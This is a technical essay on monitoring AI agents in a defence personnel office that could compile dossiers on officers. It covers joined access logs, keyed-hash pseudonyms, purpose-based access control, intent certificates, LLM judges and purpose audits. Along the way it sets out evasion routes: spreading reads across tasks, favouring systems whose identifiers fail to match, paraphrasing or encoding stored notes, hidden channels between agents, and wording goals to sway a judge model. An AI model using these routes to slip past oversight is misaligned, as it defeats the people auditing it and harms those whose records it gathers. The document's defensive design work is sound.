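A reviewer can miss a pattern even when all the evidence is in one place. Azarafrooz tested detectors on attacks spread over many sessions, using two sets of 54 scenarios. The harder set included 12 scenarios built so that no single session revealed the attack. One detector judged each session alone. Another gave a language model every request from every session, in order. Both were roughly half as successful at finding attacks in the harder set as in the easier one, even though the combined text fitted comfortably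 within the model's reading limit. A detector that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments remained effective on both sets.

The test was small and used only Claude models and first-draft instructions, so better prompting might close some of the gap. It also dealt with requests, whereas a dossier shows up in structured records of who read what. A simple program can count the entries about each person without interpreting them, if the entries are complete and identify the right person.

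### Where matching fails

Personnel systems often identify people differently. One may use the Defense Department's ten-digit identification number, another a name and date of birth, and a disciplinary office a case number. If nothing links these identifiers, the officer in the worked case looks like six separate people. The 15 accesses are then split across six systems, an average of 2.5 in each where 0.5 would be normal, and no single count looks remarkable.

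Partial matching is more dangerous than its average success rate suggests, because failures tend to concentrate in particular systems, such as the one that uses case numbers, and an agent could learn to prefer those systems. If one access in ten failed to match at random, the officer's expected count would fall only from 15 to 13.5. Incorrect matching can also merge two officers with the same name into one apparent subject, and their combined count may raise an alarm even though every read was legitimate.

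Shared accounts make it harder to tell from a log entry which agent or program made the access. A service account is a login for software rather than a person, and attaching a new agent to an existing one is often the quickest way to get it working. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent deployed this way. When it places improper orders, investigators have to reconstruct events from chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened.

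Investigators can still count reads by subject when agents share an account, because the record identifies the officer no matter who opened it. But they can no longer trace the reads to a task and check whether the task needed them. The count also becomes noisier if other software uses the account. Suppose a benefits program on the same login makes 27 more irregular reads per person each month. The dossier reads would then raise the officer's count from 30 to 42. With a standard deviation of about 5.5, hundreds of the 20,000 subjects would have counts that high by chance.

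Agents that use a person's login cause a similar problem. NIST's commentary describes people sharing their credentials with agents, and organisations running agents on staff computers under local user accounts. If an agent using a clerk's login opens a disciplinary file, the log shows that the clerk opened it, even though the clerk may not have known. NIST recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system operating it.

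Some reads never reach the source system. Many agents answer questions from a search index, a separate store of passages copied from documents. The personnel system records one access when the indexing program copies the officer's file, but does not record agents' later retrievals from that copy, even if there are hundreds. It also has no record of agents reading another agent's summary of a file, or of an agent consulting its own notes from last week. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can also outlast the permission to read its source.

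The organisation can log reads at these secondary stores, but the copied text must carry a label showing whose data it contains. Summaries easily lose such labels. In an example from Azarafrooz, one session rewrites a secret as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and a later session attaches the digest to a status update. A disciplinary finding could similarly become "some concerns about reliability" in a unit report, with nothing connecting it to the original file.

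### The places where fragments meet

Twelve records read in separate tasks are not much use as a dossier until they are combined. An agent that starts each task with an empty working memory can combine them only if it stored what it read in earlier tasks. Besides counting reads, a monitor can therefore search the places where fragments might accumulate.

Azarafrooz lists persistent agent memory, search indexes and shared scratch pads as the obvious places where information can carry over between tasks. Less obvious ones include database rows, files in shared storage, the queues that schedule later work, and settings that the next agent will read. Messages between agents also count, since one agent can pass each fragment to another without writing a file. Software can list the people mentioned in any of these and the kinds of record their details came from. A notes file that contains one officer's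 debts, travel, medical status and disciplinary history would deserve attention even if the reads that supplied it were not logged.

If the organisation erases an agent's memory after every task and gives it nowhere else to write, the agent cannot build up a file by reading one record per task. It would have to read all twelve records within a single task, which a per-task ceiling would catch.

Erasing memory works only if the agent has no hidden channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had a way to communicate. Searching what an agent has saved can also fail if the agent encodes or paraphrases the information, or saves only the record numbers.

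A clerk directing the agent needs no internal store, because they can copy each answer from the screen into a private notebook. Azarafrooz describes similar attacks, in which the attacker reconstructs an organisation chart by asking hundreds of harmless questions and keeping the answers. Only the record of reads can reveal this kind of collection.

### Federal rules on logging and agent identity

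US agencies built their logging around rules that predate AI agents. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-21-31, which set out the events that federal agencies should log and four levels of logging maturity. Agencies had to keep most logs in active storage for 12 months and in archives for another 18. National security systems come under separate rules. The memorandum was a response to cyberattacks, so its required entries concern accounts, devices, times and events, and an agency could satisfy it without recording whose file an account had opened.

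Access logs should be kept for a long time because an agent can spread its accesses over a longer period than a short log covers. Organisations also discover agents' misbehaviour late. The TechRadar article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police, which went undetected for 72 days, and an OpenAI agent's breach of a government system, which OpenAI reported to Australia 84 days later. A log kept for 30 days would no longer have covered either incident by then.

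Rules on user activity monitoring require more detailed monitoring but apply to fewer networks. Executive Order 13587 (2011) and the insider-threat standards that followed in 2012 require agencies to monitor users on classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems defines this monitoring as observing and recording the actions of an individual on any device that accesses government information. This leaves two gaps in the worked case, because many personnel records are on unclassified networks, and an agent running on a server is neither an individual nor tied to one person's device. A monitoring tool may capture every keystroke of the clerk who assigned a task but miss the records that the agent opened to complete it.

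The Privacy Act of 1974 also requires agencies to record the date, purpose and recipient of many disclosures of personal records. Agencies do not have to record disclosures to their own staff who need the records for their work. An agent's reads for such staff would probably be exempt too, so the law does not clearly require the log that would reveal a dossier assembled inside the agency.

More recent guidance addresses agents directly but is not binding. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance with the National Security Agency and four foreign partners that lists accountability gaps among the risks of agents. In October, NIST and the same two US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate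 agents, although they can also apply to those that deploy them.

NIST's work on agent identity is closer to what a joined log needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a demonstration project that would link each agent to a user, connect logged actions to the agent that took them, and track where the agent's data came from. They also asked the public how to determine the sensitivity of data "when aggregated by an agent", and whether a user who may read each source may also see the combined answer. These questions describe the dossier problem, which the paper leaves open. The project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from a search index, so it will not immediately help with reads that bypass the source system.

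The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it in October with ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, with a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, had similarly told NIST that identity systems cannot yet provide the level of detail that agents require. A defence organisation that wants a joined log now would have to build much of the delegation record itself.

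### The log as an index of everyone's records

The joined log creates its own privacy risk because it removes some of the protection that separate systems give. An entry showing that an agent opened an officer's cancer-care referral, or that an investigator's agent opened a disciplinary file, discloses the important fact even without the record's contents. Anyone who could search the log by name would have an outline of a dossier on each of the 20,000 people.

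The log exposes the people who use agents as well as the people whose records the agents access. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, following a session on tracing delegation among agents at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. An identifier that connects an agent to its user also shows what that user has been asking about. In a defence organisation, that could reveal which officers an inspector general is investigating.

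Replacing names with codes removes the simplest form of misuse. The log can store, in place of an identification number, the result of a keyed hash:

code = H(key, identification number).

The function H always gives the same code for the same person, so counts by subject still work, but nobody can compute or check a code without the secret key. The key is essential because a ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics card could try all of them against an ordinary hash within a minute. A separate office can hold the key and reveal a name only when an alert justifies it.

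Codes do not make the log anonymous, because someone who knows that an officer changed posts in March and had surgery in May may recognise the pattern of accesses. Changing the coding key every month limits how much history anyone can connect, but it also splits the count of accesses for a dossier assembled across two months.

A sealed counter goes further by preventing anyone from browsing the entries. It is a program, on protected hardware or under another office's control, that receives each coded entry, adds one to the right total and reports only when a total passes a threshold. For most of the 20,000 people, it would never disclose anything. But a total alone cannot show whether 15 reads had good reasons, so the organisation would also need to keep the detailed entries encrypted and decrypt them after an alert. Because nobody watches the counter as it runs, a matching fault could go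 unnoticed for months. Regular tests using invented subjects with known expected counts would help catch such faults.

To protect the detailed entries, an investigator could open only those connected to an alert, with a second person's approval, and could not search by name out of curiosity. Each search should create a log entry about the subject, since an investigator can assemble a dossier too. A search by name might be allowed when service members ask which agents have read their own files, because answering them requires one and they are well placed to recognise an access that makes no sense.

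An AI agent that reviewed the log would have access to everyone's history, which would undo much of this protection. The agent would also be exposed to manipulation. Azarafrooz warns that messages that look harmless separately can combine into an instruction to the model that reads them together. Adding up coded entries does not require a language model, so the organisation can use one only for the few cases that an alert has already opened, and give it only the entries for those cases.

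## Permissions tied to a declared purpose

A purpose-bound permission lets an agent open a record for one named purpose, such as settling a travel claim, but not for others. The system therefore checks whether the work calls for the record as part of deciding whether to allow access. A joined access log shows what an agent has read only afterwards, and a count of reads leaves an investigator to judge whether the work called for them.

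### From a medical oath to a formal test

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) argued that a database should protect the people described in it, much as the Hippocratic oath requires doctors to keep patients' secrets. Two of their ten principles apply directly to dossiers. The database should run only queries consistent with the purposes the organisation collected the data for, and the organisation should keep the data no longer than those purposes require.

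Their design stores the purposes in tables beside the data. For each purpose and each field, one table lists the outside recipients and how long the organisation may keep the field, and another lists the programs that may read it. In their example of an online bookseller, the shipping program may read a customer's address but not the credit card number. The bookseller may keep the list of books in an order for one month to complete the purchase and for ten years to make recommendations. The data is therefore kept until the longest of these periods ends, which matters for personnel files used throughout a career.

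Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, turned the idea into an exact test. They arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes at the top and specific ones below. Suppose a personnel office's tree has personnel work at the top, which branches into administration, readiness and security. Administration divides into pay and travel, readiness into medical review and unit reporting, and security into clearance and insider threat.

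Each record carries a set A of allowed purposes and a set F of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree, and A↓ stands for that enlarged set. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it, and F↕ stands for that set. An access with declared purpose p complies if and only if

p ∈ A↓ and p ∉ F↕.

The last four columns of this table give the result for four declared purposes.

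| Record | Allowed | Prohibited | Pay | Travel | Medical review | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel claim | Administration | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay statement | Administration, clearance | Travel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Readiness | Unit reporting | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clearance file | Security | Insider threat | No | No | No | Yes |

The pay statement shows why a prohibition on one purpose must also cover the broader purposes above it in the tree. An agent that declares the broad purpose "administration" could be settling travel, which the record prohibits, so the test denies it access. An agent that declares "pay" passes, because pay is neither above nor below travel in the tree. When a purpose is in both the allowed and prohibited sets, the prohibition takes precedence.

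The test takes little computation. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, by Byun and Li, describes a fuller version for ordinary databases. It stores each purpose as one bit in a string, so checking a label takes two elementary operations. The database adds the check to every query and leaves out any data that fail it. Enlarging the tree from 5 purposes to 14 made no substantial difference to response times.

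Byun and Li also apply the check to fields that a query uses only for filtering. Otherwise, an agent working on travel could ask for the names of all officers whose pay statements show deductions for debt. It would learn who was in debt without displaying a pay statement.

An ordinary access decision depends on the agent and the record. A purpose-bound permission also depends on the declared purpose, giving f(agent, record, purpose), but it doesn't depend on earlier accesses, so on its own it still evaluates each access separately.

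### The purpose rule in law

The Privacy Act of 1974, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, requires US agencies to let people prevent records obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The exceptions are broad. An agency may disclose a record without consent to its own employees who need it for their duties (the need-to-know condition). It may also disclose a record outside the agency for a "routine use", an announced use compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record.

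Defense Department privacy rules treat the whole department as a single agency for disclosures under the Privacy Act. An agent that gathers an officer's records from an Army office and a defence-wide pay centre therefore only has to meet the need-to-know condition, although separate health privacy rules apply to medical files. The Act exempts need-to-know disclosures from its record-keeping duty, so it doesn't require a record showing that an internal agent met the condition.

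The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) states the principle more directly, requiring organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. Judging compatibility involves weighing the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. The regulation has little bearing on US military files, and it doesn't cover national security activities. Both laws leave people to judge whether a new use is compatible with an old one, and neither supplies a purpose tree that software could apply.

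### Who declares the purpose?

The formal test takes the declared purpose as given, so it is only as reliable as whoever declares it. Byun and Li describe three ways to determine the purpose. Users can state it with each query, but relying on this alone requires trusting them completely. An organisation can register each program for a fixed purpose, which works for a simple program but fails for a complex one that reads many kinds of data for many reasons. The system can also infer the purpose from the user's job, the data and the time of day, but this is hard to do accurately.

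They chose the first method and added a check that the user's role permits the stated purpose. A role can also have conditions, such as working hours or a particular machine. The check stops a travel clerk from claiming to investigate clearances, but it doesn't stop the clerk from looking up a neighbour while claiming to settle travel expenses.

A general-purpose agent is an extreme case of the complex program that the second method can't handle. If the user declares the purpose, a dishonest user can lie to the agent as easily as to a database. An agent that declares its own purpose can justify assembling a dossier, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for reading almost any record. Alternatively, a separate component outside the agent's control could read the original assignment and work out what the task requires.

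### A certificate for each request

Zhu and Wang (2026) built such a component in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. Every tool call passes through a gateway, a server between the agent and the data. When a user makes a request, the gateway issues a certificate that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records they may involve and their maximum effect. The certificate also names the user and session and includes a digital fingerprint of the request, so that nobody can use the certificate for a different request. It expires quickly, after five minutes in their sample.

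The gateway then acts twice. It hides the tools that the request doesn't justify, so the agent never sees them as options. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway allows it only if three conditions hold together:

standing permissions cover the call, the certificate is valid, and the call stays within the certificate's bounds.

If a clerk asks the agent to settle Sergeant Lee's claim for a trip in March, the certificate might allow the agent to read only that claim and the matching orders. The agent then couldn't open another officer's disciplinary file, even though its standing permissions include it. The gateway bases each certificate only on the authenticated user's own message, so text in an attached receipt, a tool's output or the agent's memory can't widen it.

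A certificate can never grant more than the standing permissions, whatever goes wrong. However, it confines the agent to the actual request only if the component that wrote the certificate understood the request correctly. This second guarantee is weaker, but it is the one that matters for dossiers, because the agent in the worked case already has permission for all 12 extra records.

Zhu and Wang tested the system with three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The models wrote the certificates and planned the work. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous requests, no unsafe action went through, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts that a human reviewer would have had to catch. In 108 trials with legitimate requests, the agents finished none outright and produced a draft for approval in 36.

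Both zeros need qualification. The researchers did not test the same models without certificates. In a separate scripted comparison on 176 tasks, the underlying gateway let no unsafe action through even before they added certificates. Adding them limited what the agent could attempt by hiding about three-quarters of the tools. The completion rate was poor partly because the models wrote malformed tool calls, which caused 67 of the 108 legitimate trials to fail. Stronger current models would probably make far fewer of those mistakes.

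In the same work, the models identified the general kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 percent of cases, but the exact resources in only 18 to 58 percent. This matters for personnel files because reading a sergeant's travel claim and reading a colonel's are the same kind of action. They differ only in the resource bound, the part the models most often got wrong. A stricter check on the bounds, applied afterwards to the recorded trials, would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful ones from 36 to 15.

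A personnel office can avoid much of this problem because many of its tasks begin as forms. A travel claim already has a claim number and the traveller's identification number in fixed fields, so ordinary software can copy them into a certificate without a language model. Free-text requests would still need interpretation. An accurate certificate for "find out why the battalion's claims are late", for example, would have to cover several hundred people.

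### A language model as the judge

Task-based access control, which Thomas and Sandhu proposed in 1997, grants permissions when a task starts and withdraws them when it ends. It traditionally relies on a list of the permissions each known task needs, but agents invent tasks that aren't on it. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), Fleming, Kundu and Kompella propose replacing the list with a language model.

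In their design, the agent submits its goal in words. The judge drafts a set of permissions, calculates a risk score R and estimates its own uncertainty v between 0 and 1. A simple choice for R is the score of the riskiest tool in the set. The system approves the request automatically unless

R > θ₁ or v > θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are thresholds that the organisation sets. In that case a human decides. With thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6, an agent that wants to change a production firewall (R = 9.5, v = 0.75) has to wait for an analyst, while one that counts new sales leads (R = 3.0, v = 0.10) gets a token at once.

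Fleming and colleagues use these two scenarios to illustrate the design, but they ran no experiments. They leave open how to make the uncertainty estimate reliable and how to stop an agent from wording its goal to manipulate the judge. The second gap is serious here because the judge's only description of the task comes from the agent.

Even a judge that works as intended would miss a dossier assembled in small pieces across many tasks. Each permission it grants pairs a tool with an operation, such as "read" on the travel system, and so covers every traveller. The risk score also resets for each task. If reading a travel record scores 3, twelve tasks that each read one extra record would each score 3, and the system would approve them all. Fleming and colleagues suggest saving time by storing approved decisions and reusing them for identical requests, which would let a repeated pattern through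 without judgement after the first approval.

### When compiling a file is the job

Investigators at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) have to compile revealing files on people to vet them for security clearances. *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026), submitted to a House committee in February, lists 426,400 Secret-level and 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations. The agency's vetting supports more than 4 million federal personnel.

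AI is already used in this work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who describes using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. In its June strategic plan, DCSA (2026) promises at least ten AI pilots in production across the agency by early 2027 and states that people "will own every trust decision". The agency said that its current research on modernising the polygraph uses no language models, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026).

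For an agent doing clearance work, the purpose test rules out very little, because clearance legitimately covers debts, travel, family and discipline. A better test is whether the subject has an open case. The agent's permission could name the case and the person, and expire when the case closes. Opening the file of an officer with no open case would then be a clear violation, however plausible the agent's stated reason.

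That condition is weakening as vetting changes. The government's quarterly progress report, *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), announces the end of periodic reinvestigations, the scheduled reviews that reopened each file every few years. Continuous vetting replaces them with automated checks throughout a person's career. If an agent may read a file whenever vetting is under way, it may now read every cleared person's file at any time. The organisation can restore a limit by opening the full file only after an alert, such as an arrest or a new debt, and only to the agent handling that alert.

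DCSA's plan also calls for a single vetting record, "the one file", to follow each person through the whole process. This should reduce duplication and error. But an agent with permission to open the file may obtain in one read what took 12 reads in the worked case, and the count of accesses about the officer would barely rise. Protection would therefore have to depend much more on controls over who may open the file and for which case.

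### Reusing a lawful file

A file compiled properly for one purpose can still harm its subject when someone uses it for another, as in the earlier example of a disciplinary file that influences an overseas posting. One plausible route for such reuse is a central capability that the head of DCSA's insider-threat centre described in August 2025. It would integrate the agency's "vast data holdings" so that authorised staff could look for warning signs of violence or radicalisation. MeriTalk's *DCSA Leader Leveraging AI for Early Detection, Intervention* reports the plan but doesn't specify whether clearance files are among the holdings. Preventing violence is a serious reason to look at a file, but it is a different purpose from deciding whether someone may see secrets, which is presumably what the person expected when filling in the clearance form.

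The personnel table above prohibits using the clearance file for insider-threat work, so the test would refuse a direct request. But it would not stop an agent from reading the file for a legitimate clearance case and then passing a summary to the insider-threat team. Byun and Li say their model doesn't address the flow of information after a read, and Zhu and Wang say a certificate can't show that every later use of the data fits its purpose.

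A natural extension is to allow a combined file to be used only for purposes that all its records share. In the table, the pay statement permits pay and clearance work, while the diagnosis permits only medical review. They share no purpose, so nobody could lawfully hold a file containing both until a responsible official changed a label. The purpose test would then be cumulative, because each added record could shrink the list of permitted uses but never expand it.

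Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in language-model agents, find it the only mechanism that covers both leaks from combining data and inferences built up across sessions. With language models it is too restrictive, because anything in the model's working memory might have influenced its answer, so the answer has to inherit every restriction. After an agent has worked on tasks with different purposes, its output might have no permitted purpose left. Clearing the agent's memory between tasks would largely prevent this, but the control no longer applies to a summary that has lost its label.

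### Readiness, and other purposes that stretch

"Readiness" is a real and important purpose for a military organisation, but an agent allowed to read records "for readiness" may read nearly all of them, because almost any fact about a person can bear on readiness. Debt may distract a soldier, a divorce may complicate deployment, and a missed dental appointment can delay it. DCSA's plan even describes the readiness of US forces as dependent on its security services.

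The formal test offers some protection if the organisation writes its labels narrowly. An agent that declares only "readiness" can't read a diagnosis labelled "medical review", because the declared purpose has to be at least as specific as the label. If the diagnosis is labelled "readiness" instead, an agent can read it for any purpose below readiness in the tree, unless a prohibition applies. If someone later adds "predicting early resignations" under readiness, every existing record with the broad label immediately becomes available for that purpose without review.

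To limit the damage, agents should have to declare the most specific purposes in the purpose tree, and a new purpose should give access to no records until someone approves each category. Both rules create work, and the Defense Department's undefined "valid purpose" standard works against them. If the tree had 200 branches, busy staff would probably learn to pick whichever one never causes a refusal.

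### Emergencies

A strict purpose rule will sometimes block an access that could save a life. If a soldier collapses during an exercise, the medic's agent needs the soldier's allergies and medication immediately, even if the agent started the day working on supply orders. Hospitals handle such emergencies with an override called "breaking the glass", which opens a record at once and logs the access conspicuously.

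Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, add conditional purposes to the allowed and prohibited ones. A conditional purpose permits a use only when stated conditions hold. For example, "emergency care" might be permitted only when a named person invokes it, for one named patient, for one hour. Prohibitions always override permissions in Byun and Li's test, so the organisation has to make sure beforehand that the labels don't prohibit emergency care. If a record's label prohibits all medical use, invoking emergency care won't give access to it.

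The agent should never be able to invoke the override itself. Zhu and Wang's rule that a certificate can only narrow standing permissions helps here, because any widening must then come through a separate route that a human controls. A single override looks justified when its reason is urgent, so the organisation needs to check afterwards whether an emergency occurred and count how often each person declares one.

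### Thin spreading with honest purposes

The purpose test performs very differently on the two versions of the worked case. Suppose each of the six systems serves a different purpose and holds two of the 12 extra records. In the concentrated version, the agent makes all its extra reads during one task with one purpose, so the test allows two of the records and refuses the other ten.

In the thin version, all 12 can pass. The agent waits for a travel task to read the officer's travel record, then for a pay task to read the pay record. Each declared purpose is true, because the agent really is settling somebody's travel or correcting somebody's pay. If P(i) is the set of records that purpose i opens, the agent can eventually reach

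P(1) ∪ P(2) ∪ … ∪ P(6),

which covers the whole dossier. Nor does it have to wait long. With 400 tasks a day spread evenly over six purposes, it gets about 67 tasks of each kind every day.

A certificate that names the person as well as the purpose closes most of this gap, because the agent could then read the officer's records only during tasks about that officer. If every task concerns one person, as in the earlier estimate, a typical officer is the subject of about 0.6 tasks a month. Even if each of those tasks served a different purpose, the agent would need at least six to visit all six systems, which would take about ten months on average. This delay depends on accurate certificates, and tasks that cover a whole unit would shorten it. A 30-day count would also miss an agent that spread its reads over ten months.

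Another protection is to confine each agent to one purpose. An agent that handles only travel, and never pay or medical work, can reach just two of the 12 records, however many tasks it completes. It could still collect years of travel claims, which reveal a good deal about a person's movements, but it couldn't link them to a diagnosis. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. Limiting an agent to one purpose avoids much of that excess.

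The protection lasts only while the agents stay separate. If six specialists write to the same memory, they can complete the dossier by contributing two records each, though none exceeds its purpose. A coordinating agent creates the same problem without shared memory. For example, relocating an officer involves pay, travel and family housing, and an organisation might well have one agent send questions to three specialists and assemble the answers. That coordinator can gather as much information as a generalist, even if its own account can't open any personnel records. Its permissions should cover what it may receive from other agents as well as what it may read directly, and the specialists should return a conclusion such as "eligible for family housing" instead of the record behind it.

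## Auditing whether accesses served their stated purpose

A purpose-bound permission relies on a declared purpose, which may be false or cover only part of what the agent read. An audit later checks the declaration against evidence the agent did not write.

Suppose a captain asks for ten days of leave to travel within the country. The agent handling the request reads the captain's leave balance, the unit's duty roster and the captain's clearance file, and it declares "leave" as the purpose of all three reads. The office allows agents to open clearance files for leave because trips abroad sometimes need a security check, so every read passes the purpose test. The declared purpose is true, but the agent needed only the balance and the roster for this trip.

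### Whether a good plan would include the read

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, hold that an action is for a purpose if someone chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They model planning as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices made in sequence. Each action earns a reward and leads, with known probabilities, to a new state. The reward measures how well an action serves the purpose, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best plan maximises the expected value of

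r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward from the first action, r₁ from the second, and so on.

In the leave example, suppose a correct decision earns 10, reading earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. An agent that reads the balance, reads the roster and then decides scores 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Opening the clearance file first delays the decision by one step and lowers the score to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. No best plan for leave includes that read, so the auditor can conclude that the agent broke a rule allowing reads only for leave.

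An agent could avoid the penalty by opening the file after the decision, when no reward is left to delay. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also exclude redundant actions, which a plan could drop without losing reward.

The auditor compares two sets. B contains every course of action consistent with the log, and N(p) contains every course of action that a best plan for purpose p could produce without redundant steps. If

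B ∩ N(p) = ∅,

the agent cannot have been planning only for p, and the auditor has proved a violation. If the sets overlap, the audit is inconclusive, because the same actions might also be the best plan for a forbidden purpose.

The paper illustrates this with a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for another test. If the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis, sending it is a violation. If it is not, sending it is part of the best plan for treatment and also of the best plan for making money, so the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". The agent has the same deniability if the captain is going abroad and the rules require a security check, because opening the clearance file would serve the leave request and an attempt to gain leverage over the captain equally well.

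Sometimes several plans serve the purpose equally well. Suppose a register of travel restrictions would answer the security question as well as the clearance file does. Neither record is necessary, but an agent that opens either one is acting for the purpose, so the auditor has to accept both. An agent assembling a dossier can therefore choose the more revealing record every time. The auditor could prevent this by deducting a small amount from the reward for each sensitive field read, which would make the register the single best choice. In effect, this adds a rule that the agent must use the least intrusive adequate record.

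### What the planning test requires

Tschantz and colleagues surveyed 187 people to check whether their definition matches ordinary usage. The survey described a hospital worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 percent thought the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71 percent thought the worker had broken it. The questions mentioned plans explicitly, which may have influenced the answers. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an agent's reads by whether it decided the leave request correctly.

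An auditor can use the same model to judge whether it is reasonable to open a record in case it proves useful. In one example, a physician could either read the file of a patient who might never come or study general medicine. When the chance of seeing that patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the file was justified only if it would improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. An agent that opens clearance files while handling domestic leave requests, on the remote chance that one matters, would need a similarly large benefit to justify opening them.

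Someone has to build the model for each kind of task, including the actions the agent could have taken but did not. Larger models also take much longer to audit. On a laptop of the time, one audit took up to 27 seconds with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes with 16,250. Modern computers are much faster, but a model that tracks which of 20 records an agent has already read needs about a million states for that alone. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that people plan imperfectly. Because language models do too, the test would flag honest detours as well as deliberate collection.

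The method works best when each task has one purpose. An earlier version of the work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), describes a traveller from Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He could drive to either one alone, but to attend both he has to fly to both. Each flight then seems to serve both purposes, although the lecture's hosts probably wouldn't expect to pay for the flight to New York. Similarly, if an agent handled leave and security reviews in a single task, each access could seem to serve both purposes. Separating the tasks would largely avoid this problem.

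Auditing is also harder because tools often return more than an agent needs. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, test whether someone used a forbidden fact by comparing their behaviour with the best plan for someone unaware of it. In their example, an advertising network may not use a visitor's gender. One advertisement is worth 9 when shown to a woman and 3 when shown to a man, a second has the reverse values, and a neutral one is worth 7 for everyone. A network that ignored gender would show the neutral one, since each of the others would be worth an average of 6. Showing women the first advertisement is therefore inconsistent with ignoring gender. This test could reveal that a clearance file influenced a leave decision, but it would miss an agent that saved the file for later and decided the leave request without using it.

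### Whether the declared procedure took place

Many organisations already have diagrams of their procedures, which an auditor can use in place of a planning model. Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011), in *Purpose Control*, translate such a diagram into a formal process and replay the access log through it. Each log entry lists the person, their role, the record, the step of the procedure and the case (one run through the procedure). The software tracks every point the case could have reached. For each new entry, it checks whether the listed step is already under way or could come next, and reports an infringement if neither is true.

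In an invented hospital log from Petković and colleagues, a cardiologist looks for patients for a clinical trial. He declares "treatment" as his purpose because the system would otherwise show him only patients who had agreed to research. Each read is logged under a new case number, and each case starts with the cardiologist's examination. The treatment procedure requires a visit to a general practitioner and a referral first, so each case fails at its first entry when replayed against the procedure.

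A leave procedure might consist of submitting the request, checking the balance, checking the roster, deciding, and recording the decision. If the agent opened the captain's clearance file under a new leave case that nobody had submitted, replay would catch it. But if the agent opened the file during the balance check, replay would accept the read, because the software allows any action within a step under way. Petković and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on ordinary permissions to cover it, but in this example those permissions have already allowed the read.

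Listing the permitted records for each step would close the gap. Petković and colleagues decided against this because it would take considerable effort and make the diagrams hard to read. The effort may be more worthwhile for an agent service that handles a few standard forms thousands of times.

Replay also offers less protection against agents than against people. A cardiologist who wanted to fake an entire treatment case would need colleagues to perform the other steps, but an agent service that performs every step could fake one alone. A person or system that the agent cannot control therefore has to perform at least one step, such as submitting the request.

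The researchers prove that replay gives the correct answer for any procedure in which every loop includes a recorded step, but they report no measured results from a working hospital. Real staff also discuss cases by telephone and depart from procedures in emergencies, and replay can wrongly flag both as violations.

### Whether other records explain the access

Hospitals rarely have a complete description of everyone's work, but they record appointments, prescriptions and test orders. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) uses these records to look for a reason behind each access. If Dr Dave opened Alice's file and the appointments table shows that Alice had an appointment with him, the software treats the access as explained. An appointment with another doctor explains the access only if a further link, such as a shared department, connects that doctor to Dave. In general,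 an explanation is a chain of database entries leading from the patient to the employee who opened the file.

They tested this on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the files of 124,000 patients. Appointment records list doctors but not the nurses who work with them, so the software also inferred working groups from which employees opened the same patients' files.

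| Accesses tested | Evidence used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointments, visits, documents and repeat access | 90% |
| All | The same, plus inferred working groups | Over 94% |
| First access by an employee to a patient's file | Appointments, visits and documents | About 11% |
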